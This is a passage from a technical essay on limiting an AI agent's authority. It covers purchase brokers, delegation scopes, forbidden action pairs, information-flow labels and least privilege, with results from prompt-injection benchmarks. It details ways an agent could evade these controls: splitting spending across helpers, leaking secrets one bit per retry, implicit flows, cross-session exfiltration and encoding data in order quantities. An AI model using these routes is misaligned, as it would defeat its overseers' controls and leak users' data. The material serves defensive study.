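6. **Activate.** A monitor adds the machine to everything the AI system and its helpers already hold, and checks the total against the policy. If it passes, the AI system receives a reference to the machine, but never the underlying password.

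In the example, stage 5 would reveal the default identity and stage 6 would refuse the machine. The company would have paid up to $200 for a machine it can't use yet, which is a small price for keeping payroll private. The broker repeats the check each time the agent uses something it has acquired, because the policy or the machine may have changed since activation.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under eleven assumptions, nothing an agent acquires can take it beyond the policy. The most demanding are probably these:

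- Every purchase, delivery and later use goes through the broker. (Making that true is a large problem of its own.)
- The provider's answers are authentic, and the resolver covers every fact that matters to the policy. Where it can't find a fact, it assumes the worst possible value or rejects the resource.
- The system can tell when two account names belong to the same party.
- Acquisitions come from a fixed list of types, with rules that a program can always finish checking. Zhu and Wang accept this restriction because the general question of who can gain which rights is undecidable.

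Much of the work lies in satisfying the second assumption, because the resolver has to determine what each new machine can reach, just as the reviewer had to for the AI system at the start. The proofs also exclude social engineering, so they don't cover the route through the clerk.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 scripted sequences of events involving five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and helper agents. The system accepted all 20 benign sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at use. Six simpler checks, each of which examined only part of the record, such as the amount or the signed order, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang built the cases to produce this result and don't present it as a measurement of real payment systems.

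The results show that the program follows its own rules on cases its designers chose. They are very weak evidence about open deployment, where a capable planner would look for cases the designers did not include. Even if the 40 unsafe sequences were a random sample of attacks, a perfect score would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 7 percent. No AI model picked any of the actions, and no cloud provider took part. A further test used components of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and started isolated software environments on one computer. Both benign runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. These tests did not check whether a resolver can correctly read a large cloud provider's permission settings, which is where a real deployment seems most likely to go wrong.

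### Helpers that share a limit

Suppose the AI system starts two helpers to compare suppliers, and the company lets each of them place one order of up to $5,000. The plan allows only one order, but together the helpers can spend $10,000 without either exceeding its own limit. Ten helpers could spend $50,000. Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with two purchasing agents and a task that calls for one item.

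Whether this happens depends on where the company keeps the count. If both helpers hold a reference to the same purchasing service, and that service stops after one order, the total stays at $5,000 however many helpers there are. If each helper gets its own credential with its own allowance, every new credential starts a new count. Zhu and Wang prevent this by adding up all grants that come from the same issuer, belong to the same controlling party and fall under the same version of the policy, so a new grant number doesn't bring a new allowance.

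Before placing an order, a helper must reserve the amount in the shared count so that the others can't use it. Checking what is left and reserving it must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two helpers could both see "one order left" before either had reserved it.

Retries can break the limit too. Suppose a helper places an order and gets no reply. The order may have gone through, so sending it again might buy everything twice. Ordinary software handles this by putting the same identifier on every attempt, so the seller can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may instead make a new plan, change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. If it replaces a $5,000 order from one supplier with two $2,500 orders from another, the first identifier won't show that these are the same purchase.

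The reservation therefore has to stay in place until somebody finds out what happened to the first order. That can block useful work for a long time if the supplier never answers, and Zhou and Zhang treat this conflict as an open problem. A reviewer who wants a sound bound simply counts an order with an unknown outcome as money spent.

Money is also a poor measure of what an agent has gained. Zhu and Wang give the example of a task limited to one active worker, where an agent breaks the rule without spending anything by signing up four free workers, each under a different name. Refunds cause a similar problem. An agent could buy access to a service, get its money back, and buy access again, ending up with two working passwords after paying for only one. In Zhu and Wang's design, a refund restores the money, but the first password still counts against the limit until the provider confirms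 that nobody can use it.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo its effects. Zhou and Zhang note that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't stop the requests it has already submitted, and that nobody can recall information from a recipient who already has it. Credentials that expire after a fixed time are poorly suited to fast agents. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. An agent that makes 50 requests a second with a credential that lasts another minute could make 3,000 more after the company decides to withdraw permission. A credential that expires after a set number of uses limits the number of these requests, however fast the agent is.

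### Giving each helper less

Delegation, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define it in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, includes handing over authority as well as work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a rule under which that authority can only shrink. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. When an agent delegates to a helper, trusted software outside the AI model combines the parent's scope with the scope for the helper's role:

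S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A helper keeps only the permissions that appear in both its parent's scope and its own role's scope, and it inherits every prohibition from either. If its role covers ten contracts, it can't get access to an eleventh from its parent or pass that access to a helper of its own.

Muruaga adds a budget for damage. Every resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each agent has a ceiling, and its actions use up the budget below it. If bᵢ is what remains for the agent at position i in a chain of delegation, the set of resources it can still affect is

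BRᵢ = {r ∈ Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ bᵢ}.

By Muruaga's monotonicity theorem, BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁, so a helper can never affect a resource that its parent could not. The helper's resources are a subset of its parent's. Its ceiling is no higher, and whatever its parent has already used counts against it, so bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₋₁. Any score that fits within the helper's budget therefore fits within its parent's. The same argument applies to each later helper.

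The theorem is correct, but it only compares a helper with its own parent along a single chain. It does not limit what several helpers can do together. By default, Muruaga sets a helper's ceiling at 0.7 of its parent's. A parent with a ceiling of 1 could start two helpers with 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, unless the helpers draw on a common record. Such branching is normal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that delegation between agents both branches and merges.

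The theorem also covers only a helper's permissions, not its full authority, because R leaves out whatever the helper could get the clerk to do. It does not cover the rented machine's identity either, if that identity comes from the provider, outside the chain of delegation.

Then there are the scores, which people assign. Muruaga computes them as

blast(r) = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity,

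where each factor runs from 0 to 1 and reach measures how many people or systems the resource affects. Sending an external email gets 0.7 for reach, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.5 for sensitivity, which makes 0.78. An email that asks a supplier about delivery dates gets the same 0.78 as one with the whole payroll file attached, and a budget that allows the first allows the second. If somebody gave the payroll file 0.14, which is Muruaga's sample score for a calendar entry, the theorem would hold just as well.

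So the theorem bounds scores, and bounds harm only as far as the scores measure it. Muruaga requires that a resource rated at least as high as another on all three factors never gets a lower score. This catches some inconsistencies, but can't catch a factor that somebody rated too low. The narrowing of R doesn't depend on the scores, so a reviewer can probably rely on it more.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

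An agent that can read secrets but can't send anything out is fairly safe, and so is one that can send mail but knows no secrets. An agent with both permissions can leak the secrets, and so can two agents with one permission each if they can talk to each other. A reviewer who approves permissions one by one will miss this. Tallam cites an attack that split a request into subtasks that each looked harmless and succeeded in 71 percent of cases across 14 business scenarios. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limiting this kind of aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

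Zhu and Wang's design can forbid anyone from holding a given pair of permissions at once, and it applies this rule to everything under one party's control, including helpers. Muruaga lets an agent hold both permissions, but once the agent has used one, the system refuses the other for the rest of the session. Zhu and Wang's rule is stricter, and a reviewer can check it on the protection graph before the plan starts. Muruaga's rule leaves the agent free to use either permission, but it needs software that records every action as the plan runs.

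Muruaga proves that the rule works if every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one of the prohibited pairs of action types. When an agent tried the second action in a pair, the first would already be on record, and the system would refuse. The checks must run one at a time, or two helpers could each perform one of the actions at the same moment. Muruaga also prohibits certain longer sequences, because some leaks take more steps, such as reading a secret, writing it to a shared file and then sending an internal message.

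The hard part is writing the list. In one test setting, Muruaga sorted 32 office tools into 8 types of action, which gave 28 possible pairs, few enough for a person to consider each one. Muruaga prohibited 7 of these pairs and 8 longer sequences. On InjecAgent, a set of test cases in which planted text is meant to misdirect an agent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing. Tools can also be sorted wrongly. In another benchmark, a tool named DataExfiltrationTool got past the rule because an automatic classifier had filed it under "write" instead of "send".

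The most obvious pair to put on such a list is reading documents and then emailing outsiders, but that is also the purpose of the example plan. Muruaga lets the declared task lift a prohibition before the session begins, but the theorem then no longer covers that pair, so the answer to whether one supplier's prices could reach another is still "maybe". The company could protect payroll with finer categories, treating "read contracts" and "read payroll" as different actions and prohibiting only the second in combination with external email. That would also stop a program on the rented machine from reading payroll and then emailing it out, provided the machine's requests pass through the same checks.

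Muruaga's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to hijack them through text in the data they read. In 609 combinations of task and attack, the test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, whether or not the attack would have fooled the model. This suits a reviewer who assumes the planner may be hostile.

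| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rule on combinations accounted for most of the reduction in theft. The other two improvements came mainly from a separate check of whether each action fits the task the user declared. Of the 18 attacks that got through, 14 used the same type of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event, so the check couldn't distinguish them from the task. The other 4 involved reading and then deleting, a pair that wasn't on the list.

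The protection made the agents less useful. In a separate run of 949 combinations of task and attack, the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The largest drop was in banking, from 68.8 percent to 50.0 percent under the stricter setting. Muruaga also compared the system with Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. With hand-written rules, Progent stopped every attack in the settings where the two could be compared, with a similar loss of usefulness, so good results don't seem to depend on this design.

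The attacks in the main test were fixed in advance, and the attacker couldn't learn from a refusal. Muruaga also wrote a set of attacks using full knowledge of the rules. One of them worked by reading the secret in one session and sending it in the next, when the record of past actions is empty again. An able planner would probably think of this too. The company could keep the record forever, but then an agent that had once read the payroll file could never email a supplier again, even about delivery dates.

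## Following data through the plan with labels

A permanent ban on emailing suppliers after reading the payroll file is stricter than necessary, because an email about delivery dates is harmless if nothing in it comes from payroll. To allow that email and still block a leak, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents go after the AI system reads it.

Access checks don't cover the flow of data from one step to the next. In the example plan, the storage service checks whether the AI system may read a contract, and the mail service checks whether it may write to a supplier. Both checks pass even if the email contains the contract's prices. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include permission to send it. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) had already separated the right to access information from the right to pass it on. Denning knew that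 Harrison and colleagues had proved the spread of access rights can be undecidable, and looked for restrictions that would make it easy to decide whether information flow is secure.

### Labels and the join rule

In Denning's model, every file, message and variable has a label. A → B means that information labelled A may flow into something labelled B. The relation is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise, a program could get around a ban on copying from A to C by copying through B. Transitivity also means that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so a monitor can check them one at a time.

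When a program combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result gets their join, A ⊕ B, which is the least restrictive label that both A and B may flow into. The program may write the result to a place labelled C only if A ⊕ B → C. The rule has to apply even when the combination looks harmless, because if a sum could have a weaker label than the numbers in it, a program could add zero to a secret and get an unrestricted copy. A finite set of labels with this flow relation, a join and a lowest label forms a lattice.

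The simplest lattice for secrecy has two labels, public and secret, and data may flow from public to secret but not back. A richer lattice uses sets of properties as labels. Denning's example is a database of names and salaries, in which a list that pairs them has the label {name, salary}. One clerk can then see the names and another the salaries, while neither can see who earns what.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data a secrecy label and an integrity label. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and the join of two secrecy labels is the intersection of their lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. The integrity label records how far to trust the source. Its order runs from trusted to untrusted,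 so anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

### Labelling the example plan

| Data | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | public | trusted |
| 40 contracts | secret | trusted |
| Suppliers' web pages | public | untrusted |
| Summary of contracts and web pages | secret | untrusted |

(Suppliers probably wrote parts of the contracts, so a stricter reviewer would call those untrusted too.)

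The summary takes the more restrictive label in each column. An email to a supplier is a public destination, where secret data may not flow, so a monitor that enforces the labels blocks step 4. Sending the summary would require a declassification, a deliberate exception that lets secret data out. Step 5 is also blocked if the web pages influence the purchase order, because the order is then untrusted, and Costa and colleagues allow a consequential action only when the request and everything in it are trusted. Placing the order would require an endorsement, the equivalent exception for untrusted data.

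Costa and colleagues point out that the secrecy check is useful even without the integrity check. Text planted on a web page might cause the AI system to write an email, but the monitor would still keep the contracts out of that email.

Finer labels can allow part of the plan to go ahead. Suppose Alder and Birch are two of the suppliers, and each may read only its own contract, while the company may read both. Only the company may read a summary of the two contracts, but a letter based only on Alder's contract can go to Alder without an exception. The AI system would have to write each letter in a separate conversation that never included the other contracts. It would also have to decide whether to write to Alder without looking at Birch's prices, because the decision itself can reveal information about them.

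### What a skipped instruction reveals

Denning distinguished two ways information moves through a program. An explicit flow happens when an instruction copies data or computes something from it. An implicit flow happens when data determines whether an instruction runs. Take one of Denning's examples, an instruction that copies c into b if a is zero and otherwise does nothing. The explicit flow, from c to b, happens only in runs where the copying takes place. The implicit flow, from a to b, happens in every run, because someone who sees whether b has changed may learn something about a.

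Fenton, whose work Denning describes, gave the program's current position a label of its own. While the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything it writes becomes secret. This handles the branches that run. Fenton also found a short program that defeats the method by using a branch that doesn't run. Here is a version of it in Python, where the secret is whether Alder's price is above $500:

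```
high = alder_price > 500   # secret
c = False                  # public
b = False                  # public
if not high:
    c = True
if not c:
    b = True
```

| Instruction | Price above $500 | Price $500 or less |
|---|---|---|
| `if not high: c = True` | skipped, so c stays False and public | runs, so c becomes True and secret |
| `if not c: b = True` | runs, so b becomes True and stays public | skipped, so b stays False and public |

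In both runs, b ends up equal to `high` and has a public label, so the AI system could put it in an email to Birch. The mistake happens at the first `if`. When the program skips `c = True`, the tracker leaves c public, even though c still being False now reveals that the price is high.

This leak still turns up in new systems. Garby, Gordon and Sands found it in CaMeL, a leading defence for AI agents (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). In CaMeL, one model writes a program for the task without seeing untrusted data, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads that data. An interpreter tracks labels while the program runs, but it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes.

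Denning's remedy is to read the program before it runs, find all the variables that a branch could change, and raise their labels whichever way the test goes. In the example, c and b would become secret in both runs. Alternatively, the interpreter can skip this analysis and stop the program when it is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The example would then stop at `c = True` if the price were $500 or less. This still leaks one bit, because anyone who sees the program stop learns that the price is $500 or less.

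### Noninterference, and leaks of one bit at a time

The property that a reviewer would like to have is noninterference: changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an outsider can see. If P(h, l) is the public output of program P with secret input h and public input l, it requires that

P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

The same formula applies to integrity if h is the untrusted data and the output is the trusted results. Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, so a reviewer can't confirm it from the log of a single run.

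Most practical tools check a weaker version, termination-insensitive noninterference, which requires equal outputs only if both runs finish. A program that loops forever when the secret is 0, and otherwise prints 0, passes this test. To enforce the strict version, a tool would typically have to ban every loop whose length depends on a secret, or require a proof that the loop ends. Defenders of the weaker version usually argue that a run can leak only one bit, by finishing or not.

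That is little comfort if an attacker can run the program again. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security* (2011), give this example, in which the attacker chooses l:

```
while h & l:
    pass
```

The `&` compares two numbers in binary, and the loop runs forever if both have a 1 in the same position. Suppose h is Alder's price, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, which fits in ten binary digits. The attacker runs the program ten times, with l set to 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the price is $613, the program hangs for 512, 64, 32, 4 and 1, which add up to 613. Every run satisfies the termination-insensitive definition, but together the ten runs reveal the exact price. Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried a leak of this kind on a program that had passed Jif, a tool that checks information flow in Java. The program leaked one bit per second, a rate that would reveal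 a credit card number in less than a minute.

An AI agent may repeat a one-bit leak on its own, since agents normally try again when something fails. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label-tracking interpreter ran inside an ordinary retry loop that did no tracking. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt could reveal one bit, and the next attempt started with clean labels.

A single run can leak more than one bit if the program produces output along the way. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret. The last number printed is the secret. They also prove that no program that meets their termination-insensitive definition can reliably leak a secret in one run in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits. This guarantee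 is strong for a 128-bit encryption key but weak for a price with 1,024 possible values, because the counting program would reveal the price after at most 1,024 lines of output.

Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, note that potentially harmful untrusted code calls for the stronger kind of property, while the weaker one may do for trusted code. A reviewer who assumes that the planner may be hostile should want the stronger one. If it isn't available, limiting the number of attempts helps. With three attempts, and an observer who sees only whether each one finished, at most three bits escape, and that leaves at least 128 of the 1,024 prices possible on average. (Someone who can also time the attempts may learn more.)

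### Checking a written plan before it runs

A year after the lattice paper, Denning and Denning showed in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* how a compiler could check a program's flows before it ran. Such a check considers both sides of every branch, so it catches information leaked by a skipped instruction. It also prevents a trick Denning had described, in which a program attempts forbidden operations in a pattern that encodes a secret, and the program's owner reads the pattern from the log of refusals.

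Checking a plan in advance is less precise than tracking data during the run. The check has to allow for every branch, so it may reject a plan because of a flow on a branch that would never have run. It also needs to know the label of everything the program will use, whereas tracking during the run can wait until the program opens a file and label only what is there. An advance check covers only the flows written in the program, so a bug in the underlying language can still cause a leak.

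An ordinary AI agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it has no program to check. GAAP, the system described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), makes the agent write its plan as a program, which is a numbered list of tool calls and "if" instructions in a very small language. For each "if", GAAP finds the first later instruction that every route must pass through. It gives all the instructions on the routes to that point the labels of the data in the condition, including instructions that the plan ends up skipping. An interpreter then runs the plan and tracks the labels of the actual data.

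When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues and the call returns a labeled error message. A later instruction that depends on the block is therefore subject to the same restrictions as the data that caused the block.

In GAAP, labels identify particular items, such as one contract, and permissions specify which outside party may receive which item. When the plan would send an item to someone new, GAAP asks the user and saves the answer. It also keeps a log of what it has disclosed. If the AI system stores Alder's prices with an outside service on Monday and fetches a file from that service on Friday, GAAP treats the file as possibly containing those prices, unless somebody has recorded that the service never returns them.

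Plans often have to change midway. In GAAP, the plan can pass chosen results back to the model and request a new plan, and every call in the new plan then has the labels of those results. Results that the first plan didn't pass back add no labels. Labels therefore carry over when the plan changes, though this is less strict than checking one complete plan in advance.

GAAP suits a suspicious reviewer because its guarantee doesn't require trusting the model or even the user's prompt. But it protects only secrecy. It won't stop the AI system from ordering the wrong goods for $5,000 because of text on a web page, and it doesn't protect private data that somebody types directly into the prompt.

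Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every disclosure. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns, GAAP did about 10 percent worse than an unprotected agent. About 4 percent of tasks in the two public benchmarks failed because of GAAP's design. For example, one plan had a second model search for the most recent email about a password reset, and that model picked a message from an unsafe address. The planning model might have detected the problem, but it had written the instruction before seeing any email.

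Those benchmarks approved every disclosure automatically, so the figures don't account for tasks that a cautious user would have blocked. Running them cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. In another test of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, or 3.8 when it couldn't reuse earlier answers. One task needed 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them. Each "yes" declassifies data, and a user asked 57 questions will probably stop reading them.

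A type checker, the part of a compiler that rejects badly formed programs, can also check code that an agent writes for forbidden flows. Garby and colleagues describe two systems that do this. TACIT, which uses the language Scala, stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks in AgentDojo. TypeGuard, which uses Haskell, stopped all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks, but it completed only 8 of the 21 tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 with them off.

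### Labels inside an agent's loop

The alternative is to keep the agent's usual loop and label everything that passes through it. On each turn, the model receives the whole conversation and outputs a tool call, and the surrounding software adds the result to the conversation. It is very hard to tell which parts of the conversation influenced the model's reply, so the safe label for the reply is the join of all the labels in the conversation. After the agent reads one web page, the whole conversation is untrusted, and so is every action that follows.

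Label creep happens when labels get more restrictive as work goes on, until the monitor blocks nearly everything. Denning described several systems from before 1976 in which a running program's label could only rise. A rising label can also leak information. If a file disappears from a user's view because its label rose, the user learns that something secret has gone into it.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to slow label creep. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the task requires reading the data, a second model without access to tools reads it, and FIDES puts the answer in another variable. In the example plan, the AI system could have the second model summarise the web pages, and could then send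 the summary to a colleague while keeping its own conversation trusted.

Sometimes the planner has to see an answer before it can choose the next step, so FIDES can restrict the second model to "yes" or "no", or to a short list of options. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so untrusted web pages could influence a choice among three suppliers by at most about 1.6 bits. A policy may allow so small an influence, which amounts to an endorsement. But the number of bits doesn't measure the possible damage, since the one-bit answer to "should we buy now?" could cost $5,000 in the example plan.

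Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

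The second row shows the loss from label creep. In the third, FIDES recovers part of that loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allowed many actions in an untrusted conversation and the model had trouble using variables. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Today's models would presumably handle variables better, but they couldn't recover the banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, because the policy forbids that.

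Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary loop and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attack that broke the policy succeeded against either.

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. Its guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy, covers explicit flows but not implicit ones. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because, like the payroll rule, it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after any step that might have read a secret. Leaving out implicit flows matters if the planner is hostile, but FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy except when outside text misleads it. Suppose a planner has seen Alder's price and then decides which of the three suppliers will get a harmless standard letter. There are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of recipients, so the choice can convey three bits even though every letter would pass a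 check on its contents.

### A machine-checked proof for the whole agent

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers implicit flows and applies to any agent, including one that writes and runs its own code. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language with built-in conversations with a language model. A program can send the model a prompt, run the code it returns, copy the conversation for a side task, or clear it. Every value has a label, and so do the conversation and the program's current position. An `assert` instruction stops the program if a value's label is too restrictive for its destination, and `endorse` marks untrusted data as trusted.

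The main theorem is a form of termination-insensitive noninterference. It covers programs with random behaviour because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two inputs that differ only in their secrets each give a list of probabilities, one for each possible public result. A list may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The theorem is that, for any two such inputs, some third list adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both lists in every entry.

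For example, suppose that with one secret a program prints "yes" half the time, prints "no" 40 percent of the time and otherwise hangs. With another secret, it prints each answer half the time. The list (0.5, 0.5) covers both cases, so the theorem allows this program. But if a program printed "yes" 90 percent of the time with one secret and "no" 90 percent of the time with the other, any list covering both would add up to at least 1.8, so no LLMbda program can behave that way.

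An observer can also learn only a limited amount from one run. The distance between the two lists (half the sum of the differences between their entries) is at most the average of the two probabilities of hanging. In the first example, the distance and the average are both 0.05. If a program always finishes, the two lists must be identical.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and puts a placeholder in place of the result. This method gives every public result at least as high a probability as the real program does. Its probabilities are the same for both inputs because it never uses the secrets, so they form the third list that the theorem requires.

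Another theorem covers exceptions. However a program endorses untrusted data, and whatever data an attacker supplies, endorsement cannot cause a leak of secrets.

The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The interpreter that calls the model is itself a Lean program, and the theorems are about that same program, so nobody has to trust a translation from a design on paper into working code. The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

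- The model's answers follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation. A provider that quietly carried information from one conversation to another would break this.
- The tools and data sources are part of the program. In the tests, the bank was a simulation written in LLMbda.
- Somebody has labelled the sources correctly and put checks in front of every sensitive tool.
- Leaks through a program's failure to finish are tolerable, and so are leaks through timing, which the model of execution leaves out.

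Garby and colleagues then wrote an agent in LLMbda, called Randori. A model writes a program for the user's task and tries again if the program fails. In LLMbda, the error messages from a failed attempt would carry their labels into the next attempt, and soon the plan itself would be untrusted. To avoid this, Randori tests each program on an artificial bank whose data is harmless, and runs it on the real data once it works. The model can put endorsements in the program, but must write them before it sees any outside data.

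The test paired each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with each of 9 attacks, making 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues ran every pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. In both, the agent had been told to follow a file and obeyed a payment instruction in it.

That record is limited evidence for the labels because, in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that a program for the user's task would never include, such as a transfer when the user only wants a list of recent payments. An agent that writes its program before reading outside data will generally resist these attacks without any labels. The other 47 pairs (423 runs) are the real test of the labels, and both successful attacks were among them. CaMeL with its policy checks switched off resisted the attack in 279 of 282 runs on such pairs, so even the harder pairs show little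 difference between an agent that enforces labels and one that doesn't. The proof is much better evidence for LLMbda's security than the benchmark is.

The benchmark is more useful for showing what enforcement costs. This table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Agent | Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori with endorsement | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 | 63.4 |
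| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 41.5 |

With only 16 tasks, the figures without attacks are uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points in either direction, so the gap between Randori with and without endorsement could be chance. There is good reason to think the gap is real, though, because three of the tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it, which the labels block unless an exception is made. Those exceptions probably also explain much of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks on, which completed about half as many tasks.

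### After somebody has made an exception

Nearly all plans need at least one exception, so reviewers have to know which guarantees still hold after one is made. The secrecy bound still holds after an endorsement, by the theorem on exceptions. If the company endorses the supplier's name that the AI system found on a web page, the reviewer can no longer rule out that an outsider chose who gets the $5,000 order. But a finding that contract prices can't reach Birch would still be sound.

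A declassification weakens secrecy, and how much secrecy remains depends on how narrowly the declassification is defined. In Birgisson and Sabelfeld's design, the programmer names the exact expression that may become public. Suppose it is the remainder when a price is divided by 4, which reveals two bits. Their checker accepts a program that publishes this remainder and rejects one that publishes the remainder after division by 6. It also rejects a program that copies a different secret into the variable and then uses the declassification to publish information about that secret. If the checker accepts a program, the reviewer can conclude that its public output reveals nothing beyond the named expression, apart from the bit that leaks if the program fails to finish.

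Endorsements can also be narrow. Garby and colleagues describe a version that accepts only values from a fixed list of n, so an attacker should be able to pass at most log₂ n bits through each endorsement, although the researchers haven't yet proved a formal bound. This version works for categories and yes-or-no answers, but not for the account numbers and amounts that the banking tasks need. The only justification for endorsing those is that the user asked the agent to trust the file.

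Endorsements are also risky because one can lead to another. If a program endorses untrusted text and a model then writes code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can make its own endorsements. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again, or to endorse anything computed from it.

Randori's planner writes its own exceptions, called endorsements, and Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely. A reviewer who assumes that the planner may be hostile should treat each endorsement as a request that somebody else has to approve before the plan runs.

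If the AI system writes its summary before it reads any web page, the summary is secret but trusted, so no outsider can have influenced which secrets the company would release by declassifying it. The AI system still chose the words, though. Once the company declassifies a free-text summary, the answer to whether Alder's prices could reach Birch goes back to "maybe". The answer for payroll stays "no" if nothing with a payroll label has gone into the summary.

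The company could instead declassify only a short form with fixed wording and one blank for the quantity it wants to order. But if the AI system may enter any number from 1 to 1,024, that number can encode all ten bits of Alder's price. The reviewer should ask for a program that never reads the contracts to set the quantity from the stock records.

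## Cutting the plan down to the access it needs

Letting another program set the order quantity closes a leak by changing the plan, which is often easier than showing that the AI system won't use the leak. Reviewers can usually find more changes of this kind, because agents and their tools tend to have more access than the work requires. *SkillScope* (2026) reports excess permissions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or about 10 percent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

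The standard rule against excess access is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading, but has no entry for "privilege". The principle of least privilege could therefore mean least permission or least authority. *Principle of Least Authority*, a page of notes on delegation, credits Mark Miller with extending the principle in 2006 to cover whatever a program can cause through other programs.

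In the example plan, the AI system has to email suppliers, so a least-permission review would leave that permission in place. In a least-authority review, the reviewer also has to consider what those emails could lead to, including the clerk's $50,000. Reviewers need both readings because they list and remove permissions in order to reduce authority.

### Matching permissions to steps

The review itself is mostly clerical:

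1. Next to each permission, write down the step that uses it.
2. Remove every permission that has no step.
3. Narrow the others by resource, recipient, amount and time.
4. Ask whether a different plan could do the job with less.

Unlike the earlier calculations, removing unneeded permissions requires the reviewer to understand what each step is for. Relying on that understanding is safe because the reviewer uses it only to take permissions away. A mistake can break the plan or leave it with a permission it doesn't need, but the bound computed from the remaining permissions is still sound.

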